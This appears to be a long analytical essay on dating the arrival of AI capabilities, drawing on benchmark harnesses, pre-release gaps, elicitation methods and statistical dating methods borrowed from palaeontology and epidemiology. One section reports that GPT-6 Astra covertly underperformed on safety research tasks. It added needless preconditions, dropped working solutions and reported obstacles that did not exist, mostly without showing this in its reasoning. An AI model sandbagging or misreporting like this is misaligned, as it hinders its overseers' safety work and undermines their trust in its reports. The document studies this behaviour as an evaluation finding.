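| Eight of the ten tasks in the bet | Astra does one or two, according to Marcus | After September 2026, if he is right |
| The 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | Median expert forecast, if it happens before 2100 | Panel agreement in 2050 |

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

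The most quoted number in the dispute was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model saturates the test. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and a summary replaces the older part of a long history. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains at equal effort. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5%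 and 98.0%.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

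The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right. Sol had much the same help and scored far below 99.9%, though the comparison with Astra is rough because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games. Progress in the official harness was also very fast. Sol scored 7.8% there, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

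Both harnesses are reasonable. The standard one is better for comparing models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The adapter is closer to how people use Astra, and arguably to how people play, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. If any harness counts, the 90% threshold was met by 3 September 2026 at the latest, but Astra didn't meet it in the standard harness.

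ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but it scores players on how few moves they need as well as on whether they finish. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games by this measure. Astra may therefore already be better than an average person, even in the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but it made the estimate from ARC Prize's own game logs, so others can check it.

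ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard for AGI after seeing Astra's score.

### Threshold or evidence?

Most of the disagreement about AGI is over the threshold. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, and people could accept every number above and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. In the table, changing the threshold moves the date by more than twenty years, from before February 2026 to a median forecast of 2050.

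Some critics do make claims about the evidence. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human mental ability. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction. But even if Walsh is right, Chen and colleagues could reply that general intelligence doesn't require every ability, since no person has them all.

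Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the announcement for a different reason. She told Information Age that nobody can judge whether Astra has achieved AGI without a stable definition. Her objection is to the threshold, and if it holds, it counts against confident denials as much as against Huang.

The economist Basil Halperin, one of the confident deniers, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not achieved AGI. He described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is useful evidence about GPT-5.6's reliability in ordinary use, but not about what Astra could do.

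Marcus says that Astra meets only one or two of his ten points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The tasks are fixed, but the dispute is still partly about taste as well as evidence, because phrases such as "Oscar-caliber" depend heavily on the judge's taste. The bet leaves the decision to judges chosen by both sides, and until they rule, Marcus's count is the opinion of one of the bettors.

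### What makes testimony stronger

The bet is still a good model for testimony because its authors wrote down the threshold before anyone knew which systems would meet it. It allows at most about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and it rules out using ten completely separate systems. Even readers who disagree with these terms will understand what a date based on them means.

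Writing the threshold down early also lets readers check whether someone has moved it. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses Marcus of helping to write a ten-domain definition of AGI and then shifting to the ten tasks. The dates don't support this, because Marcus published the tasks in December 2024 and the definition came out the following year. Forrester also complains that some of the tasks look more like superintelligence, which is fair, since they include Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries, far beyond what an ordinary adult can do.

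Notes made at the time are better than memories. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training "in August or so" of 2022 and that OpenAI waited six months to launch it. He had the month right, but the wait was at least six and a half months. An error of a few weeks is small after four years and would matter only when dating something to the month. Memories of how well something worked are probably less reliable than memories of an event such as the end of a training run. This is a reason to be cautious about accounts from programmers such as Andrej Karpathy of when coding agents began to work for them, because developers can misjudge even their own speed.

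Public posts are dated, but people can edit or delete them later. Huang first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted the post and changed the figure to 100,000. Anyone who uses such a post as evidence should keep a copy.

Huang's bigger problem as a witness is that his company, Nvidia, sells the chips. Brockman also has an obvious interest in his company's new model, although one former incentive to declare AGI has gone. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used to cover OpenAI's models only up to AGI, so declaring AGI could have cost Microsoft its rights. The 2023 version reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

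Critics have interests too. Marcus, for example, has a bet and a long public record of scepticism to defend. A statement that serves the speaker's interest may still be true, but it is weaker evidence because the speaker might have made it whether or not it was true. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, and it built ARC-AGI-3 partly to measure this. It then reported that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

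Market prices may not be better evidence than the testimony of these people, even though investors have a stake in being right. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. Halperin thinks that share prices reflect too many other things and prefers real interest rates, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth that people expect. Real rates barely moved after Astra, but they reflect expected growth across the whole economy, and a model could match a well-educated adult for some time before growth changed much.

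Expert testimony is most useful when readers don't have to trust the expert. If an expert writes down a task, runs a named model on it and saves the full output with the date, other people can check the result. It then counts as a sighting, whatever the expert's reputation or motives.

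## Could a capability exist before anyone outside the laboratory sees it?

Outside experts can test only the models that a company lets them use, and its newest model is usually not among them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might have cyber capabilities at the highest risk level in its safety policy. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that customers first got the model on 3 September. If Astra did have those capabilities, anyone who dated them by the launch would be at least 27 days late.

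The first public sighting can come after the arrival date for reasons other than a late release. A model may have an ability that nobody has properly tried to draw out, or it may perform below its ability without notifying the user.

### In use before release

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Outsiders learned of the model that month, when Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 internal documents open on the web. The leaked drafts stated that the model had finished training, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic published the model's scores on 7 April, with no plan to release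 the model to the public, and METR published a time horizon for it on 8 May. Someone could date the model's capabilities from any of these records, but all of them came after training ended.

Mathematical proofs show the delay more exactly, because anyone can check them afterwards. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October. The next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

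The Lean check establishes that the proof is correct, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of when the models found it. A company would gain little by moving that date a few days. A bigger uncertainty is how long the models had been able to find the proof before they did. If they would have found it on any day after their training ended, the capability arrived when training ended, and 18 October is only the latest possible date. If they succeeded once in a great many attempts, the arrival date depends on how many attempts the threshold allows.

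OpenAI regularly tries unfinished models on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company found its disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI shared the disproof in May 2026, so people could check it before they could use the model.

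Academic co-authors can add a further delay. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers had generally assumed that no method could take far fewer than *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted this in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (5 October 2026), which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. The model's proof therefore predates the paper by the time that work took.

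Laboratories do not release every model they train. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. If GPT-6.1 could already do something that GPT-6 could not, customers had to wait at least seven weeks to see it.

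| Model or result | Date inside the laboratory | Date in public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | Announced 14 March 2023 | At least six and a half months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In staff use by March 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026 | At least a week |
| Astra's possible cyber capabilities | 7 August 2026 | Launched 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| Proof of the local smoothing conjecture | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 days |
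| GPT-6.1 Astra | Existed by 28 September 2026 | Not released | No end date |

We know of these cases only because the company gave the earlier date or someone leaked it, so they are not a fair sample. The table therefore does not show that delays are now down to a few weeks.

A few outsiders see models before release. METR dates its summary of a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026, and Bensinger puts the model's release in July. Such evaluations can shorten the time a capability exists before outsiders see it, but only for models that a company decides to show evaluators.

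### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR had much greater access to a company's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, internal surveys, and company-wide counts of lines of code and pull requests, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

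METR wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz explains that in return METR could describe in general terms what it had seen, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

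The public version lists four unreleased models under code names, including one from 2022. The other three are more recent: Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If Anthropic used one of these three for the 3SUM proof, the ability to find the proof could date from as early as July or as late as October, depending on the model.

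Including unreleased models also changes the measured pace of progress. When it released Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its capabilities were growing 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's figure is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and Infobae attributes the difference to the newer models. The effect on dates is small. Progress that used to take a year would take 7.1 months at the lower rate and 6.3 at the higher, a difference of about three weeks. Across METR's confidence interval, it would take between 4.3 and 8 months.

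Interpolating between public releases may give the wrong curve as well as dates that are too late, and the wrong curve matters more. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The internal models make that argument hard to believe.

An internal model's lead also depends on the capability. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, discusses scores that Anthropic published in August for its Model 2. The model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of whether AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't bother to give it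 many general skills. If the threshold for a capability's arrival were 60% on the researcher test, a general index would badly understate how far the public was behind.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at up to twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

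Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. This is a better reason to withhold training methods than dates. Anthropic could publish when each internal model first passed a public benchmark without explaining how it built the model, though rivals would learn how far ahead Anthropic was.

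### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

A company can also get more out of a publicly available model than ordinary users can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users. The figure is a loose guess, but the general point is sound, because a user who tries once with a short prompt may see only part of what a model can do.

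In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues reviewed methods that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing the best of several answers. For each method, they estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most methods, the estimate was more than a fivefold increase, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

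These estimates can be converted to time. If a method is worth a factor *G* in training compute, and the compute behind leading models grows by a factor *g* each year, then

head start = ln *G*/ln *g* years

Compute was growing roughly fourfold a year at the time. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about fourteen months of growth, and a twentyfold gain about twenty-six. The real head start would be shorter because training methods were also improving. Davidson and colleagues also worked only from other people's published results, and a method that helps with one kind of task may not help with another.

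Prompting can have a large effect because a model that writes out its working can use each intermediate result in the next step. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and one OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Tools take over steps that the model does badly, such as long calculations. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A few examples may be enough to bring out something it learned in its original training, but a large number can teach it something new.

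More recent models still gain from such help, though unevenly. The table's scores come from Anthropic's April 2026 document on Mythos Preview and are reproduced in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions, CharXiv tests how well models read scientific charts, and Terminal-Bench tests how well they complete tasks at the command line.

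| Benchmark and change | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools added | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools added | Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| CharXiv, with tools added | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% |
| CharXiv, with tools added | Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a longer time limit | Mythos Preview | 82.0% | 92.1% |
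| Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a longer time limit | GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Suppose the threshold is 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. Of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, only Mythos Preview passes without tools, which gives an arrival date of 7 April 2026. With tools, Opus 4.6 also passes, so the arrival date becomes 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released.

More time on Terminal-Bench raised Mythos Preview's score by ten points but barely changed GPT-5.4's. Because the gain differs between models, no standard correction could show what old models would have scored with better elicitation, so researchers have to run them again to find out.

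### Testing an old model with new methods

Retrospective testing means giving an old model a task with today's elicitation methods and, if it passes, dating the ability to the old model. The mildest version uses new tasks without any special help. When METR first published its time horizons in 2025, it placed models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as the latest ones. This required some very easy tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes 66 that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds. The result for GPT-2 applies to 2019 even if nobody tested it on such tasks then.

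The model must be the original version, unchanged. Models with downloadable weights are best for this, because no company can withdraw or quietly update them. An unchanged old model also has an advantage over a new one, since it can't have trained on questions written after its release.

Deciding which new methods are fair is harder. A plain instruction in English is fair, because someone could have typed it on the day the model came out. Web search is often unfair, because a 2024 model that searches the web in 2026 may find the answer in a 2025 paper. A rerun on the local smoothing conjecture with web search would now be worthless unless the tester blocked access to the proof. A harness in which a newer model plans the work or picks the best answer is also unfair. The combined system may well pass, but it could not have existed before the newer model, so it should be given the newer model's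 date.

A useful control is to run a much weaker model in the same harness. If it also passes, the harness probably accounts for most of the result. The same check works for fine-tuning. If a few hundred examples improve the old model greatly and the weak one hardly at all, the old model probably had most of the ability already. If both improve by the same amount, they probably learned the ability from the examples.

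Companies often change the model and the harness together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated the harness of its coding agent Codex. It reported that the two together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as the existing version with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison lacks a measurement of Sol in the new harness. If the new harness alone made Sol 1.5 times as fast, Astra would account for a factor of only about 1.3.

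A failed rerun is weaker evidence than a pass. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says the company trained those models to decide when and how to use tools. An older model without that training may use the same tools poorly, and it might do better with a harness designed around its weaknesses. On ARC-AGI-3, though, Sol scored 38.3% even with its reasoning preserved between moves. A different harness seems unlikely to close so large a gap, so the rerun probably doesn't move the date of a 90% score back from September to July.

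### Models that do less than they can

Even with a good harness, a model can fail a task it is able to do if it holds back. On 20 August 2026, two weeks before launching Astra, OpenAI noticed the model holding back on safety research. It added needless preconditions, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress with Astra for days, then moved quickly with a different model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

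OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Sol showed essentially no gap, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

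When scores are this low, a gap of six points can mean a large error in the date. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, the difference between 10% and 16% is about 0.54 units of capability, or nine months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues found for the period after April 2024. OpenAI's test may well have a steeper curve, which would make the error smaller. The 16% may also be slightly too low, because Astra sometimes expressed ethical doubts about capabilities research as well.

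Reading the model's reasoning would not have caught most of the problem. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run that contained even a brief ethical doubt. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests, but this is probably an undercount, given the test results.

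Astra evidently had more ability than it showed. When OpenAI subtracted one fine-tuning dataset's changes from the final model's weights, the model did better on the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. OpenAI still doesn't know the cause, partly because further experiments did not show that this dataset could explain the behaviour on its own. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, so an evaluator who adds such an instruction may record a later date for the capability.

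OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence whether the company would release it. The simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about work that looked risky. A model that hid its abilities on purpose would be harder to detect, because it might recognise the paired tasks and do equally badly on both.

Underperformance of this kind can make the estimated date too late but not too early, because a valid pass still shows that the model has the capability. When a model fails at a task its training may discourage, such as finding security flaws, a tester should try the same task under a neutral description before recording the failure.

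### Stating the date

A given threshold has only one arrival date, but the evidence may put three different limits on it. The *internal date* is when someone inside the laboratory first saw a model meet the threshold. The *public date* is when outsiders could first check this. The *elicited date* is the release date of the oldest model that passes in a later, fair rerun, and reports of it should describe the methods used.

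For a near-perfect score on Gates's multiple-choice biology questions, the internal date is September 2022 and the public date is 14 March 2023. If GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored as high when rerun with today's prompts, the elicited date would be 2020. The other two dates would not change, because they record when people first saw the capability.

Which date to use depends on the question. A study of hiring should normally use the public date, because most employers can't respond to a model they don't have. A rule about dangerous capabilities has to use the internal date if it is meant to cover the months before release. Elicited dates are best for measuring progress between generations of models, but only if every model gets the same treatment. Comparing an elicited date for a 2023 model with a public date for a 2026 model would lengthen the interval between them and make progress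 look slower than it was.

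## How do other sciences date a first appearance from an incomplete record?

People usually first observe an AI capability some time after it arrives, even when nobody is hiding it. Palaeontologists have the same problem with fossils. Very few animals become fossils, and people find only some of those, so the oldest known fossil of a species almost never comes from its first member.

Philip Signor and Jere Lipps argued in 1982 that, because the fossil record is incomplete, neither the first nor the last member of a group is likely to appear in it. This is the *Signor–Lipps effect*, though some writers call the version for origins the *Jaanusson effect*. For example, biologists thought that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the late Cretaceous, more than 65 million years ago, until someone caught a live one in 1938.

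The effect can also make a sudden change look gradual. If fifty species died out in the same week, the last known fossils of the rare ones would tend to be older than those of the common ones. A new AI model may likewise bring many abilities at once, even though people discover them one by one over the following months.

### A bound from the number of sightings

Suppose that sightings happen at random, so that every day since the arrival date is equally likely to produce one. Take the *n* earliest sightings and call the time they cover *R*. Call the unknown time from the arrival date to the last of these sightings *L*. Each of the other *n* − 1 sightings could fall anywhere in *L*, so the chance that it falls in the final stretch of length *R* is *R*/*L*. The chance that they all do is

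(*R*/*L*)^(*n* − 1)

If *L* were much longer than *R*, this chance would be tiny, because at least one sighting should have landed in the long empty stretch at the start. In 1989 David Strauss and Peter Sadler published a bound that follows from setting the chance to 5% and solving for *L*. Subtracting *R* gives the distance from the first sighting back to the bound:

*R* × (0.05^(−1/(*n* − 1)) − 1)

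The best single estimate is much closer to the first sighting, earlier by the average gap between sightings. The table gives both for sightings that span ten months.

| Number of sightings | Best estimate, months before the first | 95% bound, months before the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 190 |
| 3 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The capability could have arrived before the bound, but a record this compact would then turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound is nearly useless with two or three sightings, but it tightens quickly with more.

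Charles Marshall, in *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges* (1990), considers such intervals a useful baseline even when nobody can test their assumptions. The most important assumptions are that fossil finds are randomly distributed and that people have searched equally hard throughout. Marshall warns that both are less likely to hold when researchers combine records from several places. A list of AI results from several companies is also a combined record.

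### Allowing the rate of sightings to change

Sightings are often sparse at first and become more frequent later, and a method called *optimal linear estimation* allows for this. Roberts and Solow developed it to date a species' extinction from its last few sightings. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021) applied it with time reversed in *Dating first cases of COVID-19* to estimate when the epidemic began in each country.

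Take the *k* earliest sightings and number them forwards in time, so that *T*₁ is the one nearest the origin and *T*ₖ is the latest. (The paper describes the opposite numbering, but its formulas only work this way round.) The first step is to measure how the sightings are spread:

*v* = (1/(*k* − 1)) × Σ ln((*T*ₖ − *T*₁)/(*T*ᵢ − *T*₁)), summed over *i* = 2 to *k* − 1

If sightings come at a steady rate, *v* is a little below 1. If they start slowly and speed up, *v* is lower, and the origin is probably further back. One number is enough because the earliest values in a large sample follow roughly the same family of curves, whatever the rest of the sample looks like.

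The second step is to estimate the origin as a weighted sum of the dates, *a*₁*T*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*T*ₖ. The weights add up to 1, and they are the ones that make the expected squared error as small as possible for the measured *v*. In matrix form,

*a* = Λ⁻¹*e*/(*e*ᵀΛ⁻¹*e*), with λᵢⱼ = Γ(2*v* + *i*)Γ(*v* + *j*)/(Γ(*v* + *i*)Γ(*j*)) for *j* ≤ *i*

where *e* is a column of ones, Λ is a symmetric matrix with entries λᵢⱼ, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This looks complicated, but at *v* = 1 every sighting between the first and the last has a weight of zero, and the estimate is simply *R*/*k* before the first sighting. At lower values of *v* the estimate moves further back.

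The third step is the 95% bound, which lies before the first sighting by

*R* × *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* = (*k*/ln 20)^(−*v*)

For ten sightings over ten months and *v* = 1, the estimate is one month before the first sighting and the bound is 4.3 months before it. Strauss and Sadler's bound for the same sightings is 4 months before the first sighting, so the two methods nearly agree when the rate is steady.

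### How well the estimates have done

Roberts and colleagues estimated that the first case of COVID-19 in China occurred on 17 November 2019, with a lower bound of 4 October. Across the 203 countries and territories with enough data, the estimated first case came a median of only 4.2 days before the first confirmed case.

Later discoveries allow a few checks. In Thailand the estimate was 7 January 2020, one day before officials identified a case in a traveller from Wuhan. In France the estimate was 19 January, with a bound of 4 January, but doctors reviewing hospital records found a case in a patient admitted on 27 December 2019, eight days before the bound. In northern Italy, researchers found the virus in waste water from 18 December 2019, about two months before the bound for Italy of 16 February.

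A 95% bound should fail in about one country in twenty, so two failures among a handful of checks is a poor result. It is less bad than it looks, because people are more likely to publish a search of old samples when it finds an early case. Some early infections may also have died out without starting the national epidemic that Roberts and colleagues wanted to date. But part of the problem was surely that the method treated a period without testing as a period without cases, and hardly anyone was looking for the virus in December 2019.

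Archaeologists use the same method over much longer periods. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.30 million years old. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, estimates that human ancestors began making flaked stone tools 3.89 million years ago, nearly 600,000 years earlier.

The result depends heavily on one site, Lomekwi 3. The next oldest tools belong to the Oldowan, a simple style of flaking first seen about 2.90 million years ago. When Key used only Oldowan sites, the estimated origin was between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Adding Lomekwi 3 moved the estimate back by roughly half a million years, to 3,887,525 years ago. Key warns that such figures are far more precise than the dates of the sites allow. Nobody has found older tools that would confirm the estimate, so it is still a prediction.

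### A sighting that looks too early

Because one early sighting can move an estimate so far, researchers need a way to decide whether it belongs with the others. The *Solow–Smith test* compares the gap before the main group of sightings with the gaps inside the group. Gaps naturally get wider towards the start of a record, so the test gives the later ones more weight. Let *g* be the gap between the suspect sighting and the next one, and let *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on be the gaps that follow. With *k* sightings besides the suspect one,

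*S* = *g*/(*g* + 2*g*₁ + 3*g*₂ + … + *k g*ₖ₋₁)

*p* = (1 − *S*)^(*k* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a first gap at least this large, relative to the others, if all the sightings come from one process. Suppose five sightings are each a month apart, and someone then reports another from 8 months before the first. The weighted gaps in the main group add up to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14, so *S* = 8/22 and *p* is about 0.16, which is unusual but not alarming. If the new sighting is instead from 20 months before the first, *p* is about 0.03, and most researchers would want to know more.

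Key lists Oldowan sites at 2.90 million years ago, three more between 2.75 and 2.57 million, and one at 2.44 million. Under the test, the 400,000-year gap between Lomekwi 3 and the oldest of these gives *p* of about 0.4. A gap that long is not unusual, so Lomekwi 3 could easily be an early part of the same record.

Roberts and colleagues used the test to remove suspicious first cases before making their estimates. It flagged six countries at the 5% level, but 203 tests at that level should flag about ten by chance alone, so all six first cases may have been genuine. In Italy, removing the early case of 31 January moved the estimated origin from 1 January to 20 February, which fits the later waste water evidence less well. A low *p* is therefore a good reason to examine a sighting before deciding whether to delete it.

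### Modelling the growth itself

The methods described so far use only dates. If researchers also know how the thing they are dating grows, they can simulate that growth from the beginning. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) did this for COVID-19.

Each simulation starts with one infected person in Wuhan. Infected people infect 2.5 others on average, though most infect nobody and a few infect many. Each infection has a 15% chance of appearing in the official count, after a random delay. The simulation stops on the day of the 3,072nd detected case, because the real count reached that number on 19 January 2020. Jijón and colleagues kept a run only if its first infection came before the first real case and its case curve stayed reasonably close to the real one. They continued until they had 5,000 such runs, about 14% of the total.

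In the median run, 52 days passed between the first infection and the 3,072nd case. Counting back from 19 January 2020, the date of that case, puts the first infection at 28 November 2019, with a 95% range of 2 November to 9 December. On artificial epidemics with a known start, the median estimate was within two or three days of the true date.

This method is also less sensitive to a mistake in the first sighting. An early Chinese dataset, since corrected, put the first case on 2 December instead of 10 December, but using it moved the estimate by only about a week. By contrast, when Jijón and colleagues reran the analysis by Roberts and colleagues on corrected data, both the estimated date and the bound changed greatly.

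The model requires the growth rate and the chance of detection as inputs, and the estimate is sensitive to both. It also assumes that they stay constant and that every case descends from one first infection. AI capabilities don't spread that way. When a company releases an AI model, every copy has the ability on the same day, and one solved problem doesn't cause the next, except by encouraging more people to try.

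### The record of AI solutions to Erdős problems

Mathematics has a record we can use to try these methods. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that labels each one open or solved. An AI system meets the capability threshold here if it solves one of these problems correctly and completely, without human help on the mathematics, and nobody has found an earlier solution.

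Palaeontologists have to identify a fossil before they date it, and several famous claims of AI solutions misidentify what the AI did. The clearest case is the withdrawn claim of October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that Mehtaab Sawhney had asked ChatGPT to look for earlier work on one problem, and it gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found nine more in the same way. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately lists the ten as published solutions that GPT-5 had located, which makes them evidence that it could search the literature, not that it could solve open problems.

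AI proofs of Erdős problems repeatedly turned out not to be the first. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted an AI proof of problem #333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that problem #397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

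In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a solution to #281. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) include #281 in a table of AI's own solutions in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, but elsewhere in the paper they say someone later found a solution in the literature. It is therefore safer to leave #281 out.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki of AI work on the problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 problems that the wiki listed as solved by AI with little human involvement and no comparable earlier work, and another 24 for which someone later found comparable earlier work. Roughly three in ten of these apparent firsts therefore had a precedent, though the figure is approximate because the wiki's categories overlap and include some partial or incorrect solutions.

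The earliest surviving sighting comes from Google DeepMind. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran their agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of its most promising answers. They judged 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 were already in the literature. Of the five apparently new results, two were complete solutions, to #652 and #1051. The team published them on 29 January 2026.

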